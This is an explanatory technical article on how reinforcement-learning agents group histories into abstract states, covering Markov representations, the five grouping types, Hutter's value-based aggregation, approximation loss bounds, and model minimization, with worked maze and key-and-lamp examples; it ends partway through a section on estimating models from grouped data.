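# Implicit state abstraction in reinforcement learning: how neural value functions and policies group histories, and what that risks

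## Background: histories, lookup tables and networks

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. At each step the agent receives an observation of its environment, picks an action, and receives a number called the reward. In a small problem the agent can keep a separate record for every situation it might meet. In a large one it usually uses a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers, to compute a value or an action from a description of the situation.

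Such a network gives many different situations the same or nearly the same output, in effect sorting them into groups. The groups emerge from training without anyone choosing them. This grouping is called implicit state abstraction. Without it, an agent could learn very little in a large environment, because almost every situation it met would be new. Grouping becomes a problem when two situations that call for different actions fall into the same group.

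### States, policies and values

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) defines it with six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a transition function (the probability of each next state, for every state and action), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward may depend on the current state and action, but not on how the agent reached that state.

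A policy, written π, assigns each state a probability for every action. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The state value V^π(s) is the return the agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. Action values are convenient because an agent that has them for the best policy can act optimally just by taking the highest-valued action in each state (Lyle, 2022, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*).

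Abel's first example is a grid of four columns and three rows with one cell blocked, which leaves eleven states. Entering one corner gives a reward of +1, entering the cell below it gives −1, and every other move gives 0. The discount factor is 0.99. If every move succeeds, the agent can get from the opposite corner to the +1 corner in five moves, so the value of the starting cell under the best policy is 0.99⁴, or about 0.96.

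A state in that grid is a pair of numbers, a column and a row. Most states that people feed to neural networks are likewise lists of variables, and each distinct combination of values is a distinct state. The number of possible states therefore grows quickly as variables are added (ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 states). A function that takes such a list as input can also ignore some of the variables.

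### The Frozen T-Maze

Many agents act in partially observable environments, where the current observation leaves out something that affects later rewards or transitions. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) studies this problem in a small maze, which makes a good running example.

The agent starts at the left of the maze, where it sees a green or purple signal. It has to travel to the far right, which has one goal of each colour. The agent receives a reward of +1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal and −1 for reaching the other. It also receives −0.1 at each time step, so it does best to take the most direct path. The agent can see its location at every step, but it sees the signal only at the start. After that, the variable that carried the signal takes a dummy value. The agent can, however, remember past observations.

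The direct route to the green goal begins with a move up and the direct route to the purple goal with a move down. The two routes then stay separate, and each takes eight moves. The "frozen" part is a patch of ice in the middle of the maze that makes an agent slip from the upper path to the lower one, or from the lower to the upper. Suau and colleagues trained their agents without the ice and added it only for testing.

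An agent can score more by remembering the signal. Ignoring discounting, the right goal is worth 2 points more than the wrong one, which equals the penalty for twenty steps. If the two colours come up equally often, an agent that ignores the signal when it picks a goal averages zero from the goals and still loses points for each step.

After the first cell, though, the current observation doesn't show which signal the agent saw. An agent next to the green goal sees the same thing whether the signal was green or purple, but entering the goal is worth +1 in one case and −1 in the other. Location alone is therefore not a Markov state in this maze.

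### Why a history can always serve as a state

The fix is to let the state include the past. A history is the full sequence of observations and actions so far in an episode (one run from start to finish). In the maze, the history at time t is L₀, X₀, A₀, L₁, X₁, A₁, …, L_t, X_t, where L is the location, X the signal variable and A the action.

A history always meets the Markov condition because it contains everything the agent has seen and done. The condition requires that, once the state is known, nothing else from the agent's past improves predictions about what comes next. Some facts may remain hidden, but the history determines how probable each one is. In the maze, the history identifies the correct goal with certainty because it includes X₀, the colour of that goal.

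The drawback is that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose an agent has 4 actions and each action can lead to 2 different observations. Every step multiplies the number of possible histories by 8, so starting from a fixed first observation, there are 8^t after t steps. There are 32,768 after five steps, a little over a billion after ten, and about 10¹⁸ after twenty. Each history also gets longer with every step, so the agent never meets the same one twice within an episode.

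The maze has fewer possible histories, because the agent's moves largely determine what it sees. With four moves and fixed outcomes, there are at most 2 × 4⁸ = 131,072 histories of eight steps. The reward at the end depends only on where the agent is standing and which colour it saw, so nearly all of those histories differ in ways that don't affect what the agent should do.

A common compromise is to keep only the last few observations. Abel notes that including the last k steps in the state typically restores the Markov property, but this works only when everything that matters happened within those k steps. Suau and colleagues gave their maze agent its ten most recent observations. The direct route produces nine, counting the one at the start, so the signal is still in the window when the agent arrives. If the agent wanders for ten steps, the signal is no longer in the window. Its network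 receives the same input for any two histories that share their last ten observations, so it cannot learn to distinguish them.

### Changing one entry or many outputs

A tabular method keeps a separate entry for every state, or for every pair of a state and an action. Q-learning, the best-known example, adjusts one entry after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the state the agent has just reached, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The bracketed term is the difference between a new estimate and the old one. The new estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The step size α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of this difference added to the old estimate.

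An agent can make the final move into the green goal after a history that began with the green signal or one that began with the purple signal. Ignoring the step cost, the correct value of that move is +1 after the green signal and −1 after the purple. Both estimates start at 0. The agent plays out the green history, receives +1, and moves the estimate for that history halfway to the reward. In a lookup table, the green entry is now 0.5 and the purple entry is still 0, so the update has made the purple estimate neither more nor less accurate.

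A function approximator computes its estimates from shared parameters. The simplest possible version for this case has two weights:

q = w₁ × (next to the green goal) + w₂ × (signal was green)

Each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false, and both weights start at 0. After the same experience, training raises both weights, say by 0.25 each, because both brackets were 1. The estimate for the green history is 0.5, as before. But the estimate for the purple history has also risen, to 0.25, although the agent has never taken the purple signal to that cell and the correct answer there is −1.

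The function can fit both histories exactly, with w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 2. But data from green histories alone doesn't steer training toward those weights. If w₂ stays at or near zero, the function's output depends little or not at all on the signal.

Function approximation still has an advantage over tables, because it can estimate values for states the agent has no data on. *Value Function Approximation*, a set of University of Edinburgh course slides, gives an example in which an agent has estimates of the number of steps to a goal from six locations and no data for two others. A table leaves those two at their initial values, while a function can estimate them from the other six. The estimates will be useful if nearby locations have similar values. In a large environment, the agent may never visit most states, so some guessing of this kind is unavoidable.

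A neural network does the same thing as the two-weight function, with far more weights and several layers between input and output. Lyle observes that sharing between states arises in such networks even when nothing in the training objective requires it, because of the kinds of function networks tend to learn. Lyle calls the spread of an update from one state to others "interference", and warns that too much of it can make learning unstable.

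### Groupings and aliasing

A state abstraction, or grouping, is a function φ that maps each state or history to an abstract state. Two histories h and h′ belong to the same group when φ(h) = φ(h′). The group that contains h is called the equivalence class of h.

Abel gives an example of a harmless grouping, in which an agent has to walk down a wide hallway to an exit at the far end. The agent's state is a pair of coordinates, one across the hallway and one along it. Nothing blocks the way, so the position across the hallway doesn't affect the best action or its value. If the hallway is 5 cells wide and 20 long, dropping that coordinate reduces the number of states from 100 to 20, and the agent can still act as well as before.

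The maze's histories can also be grouped by current location only, but every cell then holds both green and purple histories. A single estimate for the last move into the green goal must cover both +1 and −1, and if the two kinds of history are equally common, the best estimate is 0. This is state aliasing, in which histories that the agent needs to tell apart share one representation. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and keep the starting cell and the signal but drop the current location. That grouping sorts all the maze's histories into two classes, so the agent can tell the colour of its goal but not its own location.

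The hallway and the maze involve the same mechanism, a function that drops a variable. Suau and colleagues, following earlier work by Andrew McCallum, describe abstraction and aliasing as two aspects of the same thing. The two differ in whether the dropped variable matters to the task, and there are formal tests for that.

Someone has to specify φ explicitly for a lookup table, but a network leaves it implicit, and there is more than one way to define it. Lyle suggests treating the network's internal features as the abstraction and the remaining layers as a value function on top of it. Another option is to group two histories when the network's final outputs for them, either values or action probabilities, match. These definitions can produce different groupings. For example, a policy network may give two histories the same action while a value network trained on the same task gives them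 quite different values.

"Nearly the same output" also needs a tolerance, and matching within a tolerance does not divide histories into distinct classes. Suppose three histories have values of 0.50, 0.58 and 0.66, and values within 0.1 of each other count as a match. The first matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first does not match the third. Abel lists several tolerance-based groupings with this problem. A statement that a network "groups" certain histories is therefore incomplete unless it includes the output compared and the tolerance used.

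### The agent in the maze

Suau and colleagues trained agents with two widely used algorithms, deep Q-network (DQN) and proximal policy optimization (PPO). DQN is an off-policy algorithm that trains a network to estimate action values from a store of past experience, much of which earlier policies collected. PPO is an on-policy algorithm that adjusts the policy's parameters using only data that the current policy has just collected.

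Suppose one of these agents has finished training and reaches the correct goal every time. Its network might use the signal all the way to the end. It might also use the signal only for the first move, because on the agent's usual routes the upper path always means green and the lower path always means purple. Suau and colleagues call this effect of an agent's own behaviour "policy confounding". Agents with these two networks would earn the same reward in training but behave differently on the ice. Anyone who has to train or judge such an agent therefore needs to find out, from something other than the reward, which histories it treats alike and whether that is safe.

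## Deciding which histories an agent must tell apart

Whether two histories can safely share a group depends on what the agent will use the group for. An agent that has to predict what happens next must tell more histories apart than one that only has to pick good actions. The conditions for grouping histories range in strictness between these two cases, and the strictest is the easiest to check by hand.

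### Matching rewards and transitions

A grouping φ meets the strictest condition if, whenever φ(h) = φ(h′), two things hold for every action a:

- The expected reward is the same: E[r | h, a] = E[r | h′, a].
- For every group C, the probability that the next history falls in C is the same after h and a as after h′ and a.

Under the second requirement, two histories in the same group may lead to completely different next histories, as long as those next histories fall into the same groups with the same probabilities.

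Suau and colleagues call a representation with both properties Markov. Other authors call the relation between the members "bisimulation" and the grouping a "model-irrelevance abstraction", and *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that every such abstraction comes from a bisimulation. As *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) recounts, the idea goes back at least to 1960, when Kemeny and Snell studied "lumpable" Markov chains, which remain Markov chains when their states are merged. Most early work grouped states. The version for pairs of histories above follows *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024). *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) also groups histories, and its training objective has one term for each requirement: predicting the current reward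 and predicting the network's own next internal state.

In the T-maze, grouping histories by location alone fails only at the goals, where the reward also depends on the signal. The next location depends only on the current location and the move, and the step penalty is the same whatever the signal was.

Keeping the signal only in the cells next to the goals is not enough, because the second requirement then fails one step earlier. From the cell before, a move forward always leads to the group "next to the green goal, signal was green" if the signal was green and never otherwise. So that cell must be split by signal too, and so must each cell before it, back to the start. This also matters in practice. A function of the full history can ignore the signal in earlier cells and use it next to the goals, because the history still contains X₀, but an agent that updates a running memory from its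 last memory and its newest observation can't recover the signal once it has dropped it.

The starting signal alone meets the second requirement because it never changes, but it fails the first because rewards also depend on location. The pair (X₀, L_t), which combines the starting signal with the current location, meets both requirements at every cell.

### Minimal representations and superfluous variables

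Many other representations of the maze are Markov, including the full history. Suau and colleagues mention one that combines the starting signal, the current location and the current signal variable, which holds a dummy value after the first cell. They call a representation *minimal* if it is Markov and stops being Markov when any of its variables is dropped. The pair (X₀, L_t) is minimal because neither variable is Markov on its own.

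A variable is *superfluous* if it appears in no minimal representation. In the maze, Suau and colleagues count every variable except X₀ and L_t as superfluous. A task can have more than one minimal representation, so an agent can sometimes drop a variable that isn't superfluous. Suppose the maze also played a high tone for green and a low tone for purple. The signal and location would form one minimal representation, and the tone and location would form another. Neither the signal nor the tone would be superfluous, but the agent could drop either one if it kept the other.

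Anyone listing the variables for a real task will want the shortest list, but a minimal representation can be longer, because the definition compares it only with its own subsets. In a maze where every move has a fixed outcome, for example, the complete list of past moves determines the location. "Signal plus all past moves" therefore seems to satisfy the definition too, although Suau and colleagues recognise only signal plus location.

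### Five types of grouping

A Markov representation often keeps more than an agent needs in order to act well. In 2006 Li, Walsh and Littman sorted existing methods into five types, each with a looser condition than the one before. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, restate the types along with the main results on planning and learning:

| Type | What members of a group share | Is the best policy for the grouped model optimal in the real task? | Q-learning on the groups |
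|---|---|---|---|
| φ_model | Rewards, and the chance of reaching each group | Yes | Converges to an optimal policy |
| φ_Qπ | Action values under every policy | Yes | Converges to an optimal policy |
| φ_Q* | Optimal values of all actions | Yes | Converges to an optimal policy |
| φ_a* | The best action and its value | Yes | May not converge unless the agent's behaviour stays fixed, but the highest-valued actions are optimal either way |
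| φ_π* | The best action | Not always | Can converge to values whose highest-valued actions are suboptimal |

The table lists types of grouping from finest to coarsest, and a grouping of any type also belongs to every type below it. Small examples show what is lost with each step down.

- *From φ_model to φ_Qπ.* One state pays 0.9 at once and the episode ends. Another pays nothing now and 1 at the next step, whatever the agent does. With a discount factor of 0.9, both are worth 0.9 under every policy, even though their rewards differ.
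- *From φ_Qπ to φ_Q\*.* Two states each lead to a room where the best action pays 1. The worst action pays 0 in one room and −10 in the other. The two states look the same to an agent that acts optimally from then on and very different to a careless one.
- *From φ_Q\* to φ_a\*.* The best action and its value match, but a mistake costs more in one state than in the other.
- *From φ_a\* to φ_π\*.* A cell one step from the goal and a cell ten steps away both call for a move to the right, and their values differ.

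(The phrase "every policy" in φ_Qπ needs some care. It has to mean policies that treat the members of a group alike. A policy that can still tell two members apart can give them different values just by acting differently in each.)

Walsh and colleagues give an example in which three of the types keep different variables. An agent moves around a grid, and its state consists of its coordinates X and Y, a colour and a counter. One action raises the counter by one and always carries a penalty of 1. Another raises the colour by one and carries a penalty of 1 plus the current colour. The φ_Q* grouping keeps the colour, X and Y, because the colour changes the value of the colour-raising action. The φ_a* grouping keeps only X and Y, because raising the colour is never the best action. The φ_π* grouping keeps only X. When Walsh and colleagues transferred the φ_π* grouping to related grids and planned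 with it, they got a suboptimal policy.

This failure can occur even though a grouping by best action can always express an optimal policy, because the agent has to find that policy from averaged data. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) gives a two-state example. Action α pays 1/6 in state 0 and 1 in state 1, and always leads to state 0. Action β pays 0 in state 0 and 1/2 in state 1, and leads to either state with equal probability. The discount factor is 0, so only the immediate reward counts, and α is better in both states. An agent that keeps choosing α stays in state 0 and earns 1/6 per step, while one that keeps choosing β spends half its time in each state and averages 1/4. If the two states are merged, the model therefore ranks β above α, although α is better in both. Hutter notes that this example works for any discount factor below 2/5, and that other examples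 cover every value below 1.

The learning process may not reveal the mistake. Singh and Jaakkola proved that, if the agent's experience settles into stable frequencies, Q-learning on grouped states converges to the solution of a decision process built from the average transitions and rewards. It converges even if those averages are useless, so a learning curve that levels off is not evidence that the grouping is sound. Walsh and colleagues acknowledge, however, that methods that search for a policy directly, without learning values, may still work with φ_π*.

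Even φ_π* does not let the maze agent rely on location alone. Suppose the agent stands next to the green goal after a purple signal. Entering the green goal yields −1.1, including the step penalty. Going back through the start to the purple goal takes 15 moves and yields 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 (ignoring discounting), so turning back is better. After a green signal, the best action is to enter the green goal, so the best action at that cell depends on the signal.

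Researchers now also apply this taxonomy to language-model agents. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes its own criterion alongside these types, under which a compact state is good enough if a fixed agent, treated as a black box, performs well with it. This guarantee is weaker than any in the first four rows of the table because it covers only that agent's performance, and a better agent might need the missing information.

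### Grouping by value when the groups aren't Markov

The results in the table apply to tasks with a finite set of states that the agent visits repeatedly. Histories are different because each one occurs only once. Hutter's paper deals with histories directly and assumes almost nothing about the environment, whose next observation and reward may depend on the entire past.

Hutter's method takes a grouping of histories and builds a substitute Markov decision process whose states are the groups. For each group and action, it averages the probabilities of each next group and reward over the histories in the group, using any set of weights. The substitute is Markov by construction, even though the real sequence of groups usually isn't. Hutter proves that if the optimal value of each action is the same for all histories in a group, then the best policy for the substitute is also optimal in the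 real environment.

The proof rests on the equation that defines optimal action values:

Q\*(h, a) = E[r + γV\*(h′) | h, a]

Here h′ is the next history, and V\* is the value of the best action there. Averaging both sides over the histories in one group leaves the left side unchanged, because all its values are equal. On the right, V\*(h′) depends only on which group h′ belongs to, so the average equals the right side of the substitute process's equation. The true optimal values therefore solve that equation, which has only one solution. In the α and β example, the values in the merged group are unequal, so averaging changes the left side and the argument fails.

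Hutter illustrates the theorem with four states, named 00, 01, 10 and 11, which the grouping sorts by their second digit. With a discount factor of 0.9, state 00 pays about 0.24 and then moves to either group with equal probability. State 10 pays nothing and always moves to the group ending in 1. Neither the rewards nor the transitions match, so this grouping is nowhere near Markov. But the values are about 4.74 for both states ending in 0 and 5.26 for both ending in 1:

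- State 00: 0.24 + 0.9 × (½ × 4.74 + ½ × 5.26) ≈ 4.74
- State 10: 0 + 0.9 × 5.26 ≈ 4.74

An agent can therefore treat the four states as two and lose nothing.

The theorem still has strict conditions. The values have to match for every action, including ones a good agent would never choose, and the number of actions has to be finite and, in practice, small. To learn the substitute process from experience, the agent has to keep trying every action in every group, and the averages it collects have to converge. Hutter also acknowledges a circularity, since anyone who already knows the optimal action values doesn't need a grouping. Hutter answers that the theorem helps when a learning method chooses among candidate groupings, because the method can look for one that fits the values without checking whether the groups are Markov.

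Hutter also bounds how many groups such a scheme needs. If the designer accepts a loss of ε′ and the agent has |A| actions, (3 / (ε′(1 − γ)³))^|A| groups are enough for any environment whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. This bound doesn't depend on the number of possible observations or the length of the history, but it can still be enormous. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and an accepted loss of 1, it is 9 million groups for two actions and about 8 × 10¹³ for four.

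Two later papers extend the result. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) lets the grouping relabel actions as well as merge histories. For example, if the upper and lower halves of the T-maze are mirror images, the grouping could merge a green history with its purple reflection by swapping "up" and "down". *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that Q-learning converges when optimal action values are exactly equal within groups, even if the dynamics depend on the full history. It leaves open the case where the values are only nearly equal, which includes neural networks trained by Q-learning, because off-policy learning with function approximation can diverge.

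### What nearly equal values cost

Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, work out how much an agent can lose when the values in a group are close but not equal. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the task is an ordinary Markov decision process, and that the optimal values of any two states in a group differ by at most ε for every action. If the agent then follows the best policy for the grouped model, its loss from any starting state satisfies:

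V\*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

Hutter's paper gives the same bound for histories, with the same constant. First, the grouped model adds an error of up to ε at each step, and with discounting these errors sum to at most ε/(1 − γ) in any action value. Second, the agent may overrate a bad action and underrate the best one, each by that much, so a single choice can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ) in value. Third, the agent can make such a choice at every step, which multiplies the bound by another 1/(1 − γ).

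Since no reward exceeds 1, no policy can have a value above 1/(1 − γ). The bound reaches this limit at ε = (1 − γ)/2 and is uninformative from that point on.

| Discount factor | Highest possible value | Bound on the loss | Bound is empty from | ε needed to guarantee a loss of at most 1% of the highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 200ε | ε = 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 800ε | ε = 0.025 | 0.00025 |
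| 0.99 | 100 | 20,000ε | ε = 0.005 | 0.00005 |

At a discount factor of 0.99, the bound guarantees a loss of 1% or less only if the values in a group differ by no more than 0.00005 on a scale that runs to 100. A trained network's estimates are unlikely to be that accurate.

Abel's dissertation restates the bound with the maximum reward as an extra factor. This changes nothing when rewards range from 0 to 1. In general the factor looks unnecessary, because multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies both ε and the loss by ten, and the formula derived in the dissertation's proof doesn't include it.

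Grouping histories by rewards and transitions is the safest type of grouping when the match is exact, but it has the weakest guarantee when the match is approximate. Its bound is then much worse than the bound for approximately matching values. It grows with the number of states because small errors in the chance of reaching each group can add up across all the groups. For 100 states and a discount factor of 0.9, the 2016 formula gives about 180,000ε. Abel's dissertation reports that other researchers found a mistake in that proof and improved the result by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which would lower the bound to about 18,000ε.

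These are worst cases, in which every error hurts the agent's performance at every step. Bounds that weight errors by how often the agent visits each state can be tighter. Abel and colleagues also measured the actual loss on five small tasks with a discount factor of 0.95. They solved each task, then merged states with similar values.

In a grid of 40 cells where moving up is always best, merging states with exactly equal values left 10 groups and lost no value. In a ten-state chain, the agent still behaved optimally as ε rose and the number of groups fell. In a taxi task with 626 states, the value held until ε reached about 0.025, then dropped because the agent could no longer complete the trip that earns the reward. (The bound also becomes uninformative at the same ε, probably by coincidence.) In a random task with 100 states, the value fell gradually because many policies were nearly as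 good as the best one. Tasks in which missing one distinction blocks all reward, such as reaching the right goal in the maze, seem more likely to behave like the taxi task.

Matching action values within a tolerance doesn't produce distinct classes, so Hutter and Abel also describe rounding each value to a grid and grouping the states whose rounded values agree. Rounding down to multiples of 0.1 puts values of 0.50 and 0.58 in one group and 0.66 in the next. Separating 0.58 from 0.66, even though they are close, creates an extra group but doesn't harm the policy.

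### When the reward changes

All five types depend on the reward, so a grouping that suits one task may fail on another in the same environment. In the wide hallway, the agent can ignore its position across the hall if the only reward is at the exit. If a coin against the left wall also gives a reward, the agent's position across the hall affects both the best action and its value.

Any grouping that merges histories fails for some possible reward. If two histories are in the same group, a reward could be 1 after the first and 0 after the second, and the grouping could not represent that difference.

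A Markov grouping, though, remains Markov if the new reward depends only on the group and the action, because the requirement on transitions doesn't involve rewards. Grouping by value has no such guarantee. In Hutter's four-state example, states 00 and 10 have the same value but different transitions. Suppose a new task lasts one step and gives a reward of 1 if the next state ends in 1. State 10 always leads to that reward and state 00 does so half the time, so their values are now 1 and 0.5, and the two states no longer belong in the same group.

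A change in the discount factor can have the same effect. The state that gives a reward of 0.9 now and the state that gives a reward of 1 at the next step are worth the same at a discount factor of 0.9. At 0.99, the first is still worth 0.9 but the second is worth 0.99. A Markov grouping doesn't depend on the discount factor, so it would have kept the two states apart in both cases.

To handle changing tasks, Walsh and colleagues identify the relevant variables in several sample tasks and keep every variable that matters in at least one. They warn that the list may still omit variables a new task needs if the sample is small or the new task is unusual.

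### Listing the variables a task requires

A designer can use these definitions in a pen-and-paper procedure before training. The goal is a Markov representation, because that type doesn't require knowing the optimal values.

1. Write down every reward, and everything that ends an episode, along with the variables that determine each one.
2. For each variable on the list, ask what determines its next value, given the action. Add those variables, and repeat until nothing new appears. If the agent can't observe a variable directly, replace it with the past observations that reveal it.
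3. Try to remove the variables one at a time. Look for two possible histories that differ only in that variable and an action after which the rewards, or the chances of what comes next, differ. If there is no such pair, remove the variable and test the remaining ones again, since two variables may stand in for each other.
4. In step 3, consider every action and every history that is possible in the environment, including those a well-trained agent would avoid. A variable can look unnecessary on one policy's usual paths and still be needed elsewhere.
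5. Repeat the procedure for every reward and every change to the environment that the agent may face, and keep any variable that appears on at least one list.
6. Check that the agent's input or memory still holds each variable when the agent needs it.

If the list is too long to be practical, the designer can also drop variables that don't affect any optimal action value, but should record the reward and discount factor for which this holds.

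In the maze, step 1 gives the current location and the colour of the correct goal. Step 2 adds nothing, because the next location depends on the current location and the move, and the colour never changes. The colour is hidden after the first cell, so the starting signal takes its place. Neither variable can be dropped in step 3. In step 5, the designer might consider the ice, which changes where some moves lead, but the next location still depends only on the current location and the move, so the list remains X₀ and L_t. Step 6 shows that the ten-observation window can lose the signal on a long route.

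## Grouping states before learning, for a lookup table

Someone who has a full model of the task, meaning the rewards and transition probabilities for every state and action, can have a program group the states instead of working out a list of variables by hand. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) presents the standard algorithm, which Givan, Dean and Greig returned to in 2003. The algorithm produces a Markov grouping, so a lookup table needs one row per group instead of one per state.

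### Splitting until nothing splits

The algorithm starts with as few groups as the rewards allow and then only ever splits them:

1. Put two states in the same group if every action earns the same reward in both.
2. Pick a group C, a target group B and an action. For each state in C, add up the probabilities of moving to any state in B.
3. If the totals differ within C, replace C with smaller groups, one for each total.
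4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no group splits for any target and action.

The algorithm separates only states that must end up in different groups. If two states differ in their chance of reaching group B, later passes can only divide B into pieces, and the states must still differ in their chance of reaching at least one piece. Dean and Givan prove that the algorithm finds the coarsest Markov grouping that respects the starting groups, regardless of the order in which it makes the splits. It makes at most as many splits as there are final groups, and the number of checks grows with the square of the number of final groups.

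### A key and a lamp

An invented task has two rooms. Room A contains a key, and room B has a locked door. The agent can "go" to the other room or "use" whatever is in its current one. In room A, "use" picks up the key with probability 0.8. In room B, "use" tries the door, which opens only if the agent has the key. Opening the door gives a reward of 1 and puts the agent back in room A without the key. Everything else gives 0. A lamp turns red or blue at random at every step.

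A state consists of the room, whether the agent has the key, and the lamp's colour, which makes eight states. Each row below covers two of them, one per colour:

| State | "Go" leads to | "Use" leads to |
|---|---|---|
| A, no key | B, no key | A, key (0.8) or A, no key (0.2) |
| A, key | B, key | A, key |
| B, key | A, key | A, no key, with a reward of 1 |
| B, no key | A, no key | B, no key |

The algorithm needs two passes to reach its final groups, and a third to confirm that nothing else splits:

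| Stage | Groups | Reason for the next split |
|---|---|---|
| Start | B with key (2 states); all others (6) | "Go" from A with key always reaches the first group. The other four states can't reach it in one step. |
| After pass 1 | B with key (2); A with key (2); no key, either room (4) | "Use" reaches "A with key" with probability 0.8 from room A and 0 from room B. |
| After pass 2 | B with key (2); A with key (2); A, no key (2); B, no key (2) | None |

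The rewards alone separated only one pair of states from the rest. The key matters in room A because of what it lets the agent do in room B, and the algorithm found this by working backwards from the reward.

The lamp never causes a split. From "A, no key, red", picking up the key leads to "A, key, red" with probability 0.4 and to "A, key, blue" with probability 0.4, for a total of 0.8. The total is the same when the lamp starts blue. It would also be the same if the lamp alternated between the colours, although the individual probabilities would differ. With a hundred colours, the task would have 400 states but still only four groups.

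Here refinement in effect drops one variable from every state, but it can also drop a variable from only some states. Dean and Givan's example has three yes-or-no variables, A, B and C, and a reward whenever A is true. Their algorithm sorts the eight states into three groups: A true, A false with B true, and A false with B false. C never matters, and B matters only while A is false. Dropping only whole variables would leave A and B, which make four groups.

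### Values on the grouped table

The agent can now run ordinary Q-learning with the group in place of the state. With a discount factor of 0.9, the correct values in the key task are:

| Group | Go | Use |
|---|---|---|
| A, no key | 2.22 | 2.74 |
| A, key | 3.12 | 2.80 |
| B, key | 2.80 | 3.46 |
| B, no key | 2.46 | 2.22 |

The table has 8 entries instead of 16, and experience under a red lamp also improves the estimates for a blue lamp. *Concurrent Learning with Aggregated States via Randomized Least Squares Value Iteration* (2025) notes that the data and computation a full table requires grow at least in proportion to the number of state-action pairs.

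Some entries are still duplicates. The agent ends up in room A with the key and no reward whether it uses room A while already holding the key or carries the key there from B, so both entries are worth 2.80. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States* (2019) groups state-action pairs instead of states, which would let such entries merge, reducing the table to six. Its version of Q-learning adds a bonus that steers the agent towards parts of the task it has rarely tried. If the pairs in a group differ in value, then in some tasks no algorithm restricted to those groups can find the best policy.

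If the model is exactly right, a program can compute the values directly, without learning. Learning on the grouped table makes sense when someone knows enough about the task to form the groups but not enough to trust the model's numbers.

### What the tabular route costs

The main drawback of grouping states before learning is that it requires a model. Starre (2025) points out in *Lost in abstraction* that building a good grouping takes knowledge of how the environment works, which a reinforcement learning agent usually lacks. In one of the thesis's examples, a robot carrying coffee across a small grid can ignore one coordinate, like the agent in the wide hallway, until someone puts a trash can in its way.

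Refining a model estimated from data is also awkward. Suppose the agent tries to pick up the key 100 times under each lamp colour and succeeds 78 times under red and 83 times under blue. The algorithm splits the states by lamp colour because 0.78 and 0.83 are not equal, although they may differ only by chance. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2004), in *Metrics For Finite Markov Decision Processes*, object to exact matching for this reason and instead measure how far apart two states are.

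The obvious fix is to allow a tolerance. *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (Dean, Givan and Leach, 2013; first presented in 1997) splits a group only when its members' probabilities differ by more than ε. The grouped model then records a range for each transition probability instead of a single number. A planner can look for the policy with the best worst-case performance within those ranges, and that policy is guaranteed to do at least as well as its worst case in the original task.

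But the result now depends on arbitrary choices, because a state between two others can join either, and the choice affects later splits. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003) prove in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the smallest approximate model is NP-hard (no known method is fast in every case), even when the model is a plain table.

They also recommend limiting the total difference across all target groups rather than the difference for each group. For example, one state might lead to ten groups with probability 0.1 each, and another to ten other groups with the same probabilities. No single probability differs by more than 0.1, so a tolerance of 0.1 per group would merge the two states even though they never lead to the same group. Their total difference is 2, the largest possible. *Approximate Bisimulation Minimisation* (2021) uses this total in its splitting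 step.

Even with a perfect model, there can be too many states for any program to check one at a time. A black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, or about 10³⁰. Dean and Givan avoid listing states by describing each group with a logical formula over the variables. Finding the coarsest grouping in this form is NP-hard, even when that grouping has a short description. Other splitting rules need less computation but sometimes split groups more than necessary. The best policy for the resulting groups is still optimal.

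Long histories rarely recur, so a model of them can't be estimated by counting. Dean and Givan suggest grouping the hidden states instead, starting with groups that share the same observation and reward, then refining them. In the T-maze, the hidden states would be pairs of location and goal colour. This shrinks the model, but it requires knowing the hidden dynamics, and the agent must still infer its probable hidden state from its history.

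### Data gathered through a fixed grouping

Often an expert supplies the grouping, and the agent has to estimate the model from data in which it sees only groups. Most earlier guarantees treat repeated outcomes of one action in one state as independent samples, whether by oversight or by assumption. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that these outcomes may not be independent when the "state" is a group.

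Their counterexample has four states and one action. States 1 and 2 form group X, state 3 is group Y and state 4 is group Z. State 1 leads to Y with probability 0.6 and to Z with probability 0.4, and state 2 has these probabilities reversed. Y always leads to state 1, and Z to state 2. The agent starts in state 1 and sees only the group's letter.

The first time the agent leaves X, it goes to Y with probability 0.6. The second time, it does so with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The probability that it goes to Y both times is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, because a visit to Y returns the agent to state 1, where Y is again the more likely outcome. If the two outcomes were independent, this probability would be 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312. The dependence is mild here, so about 150 of these samples estimate the long-run frequency of Y as precisely as 100 independent ones would.

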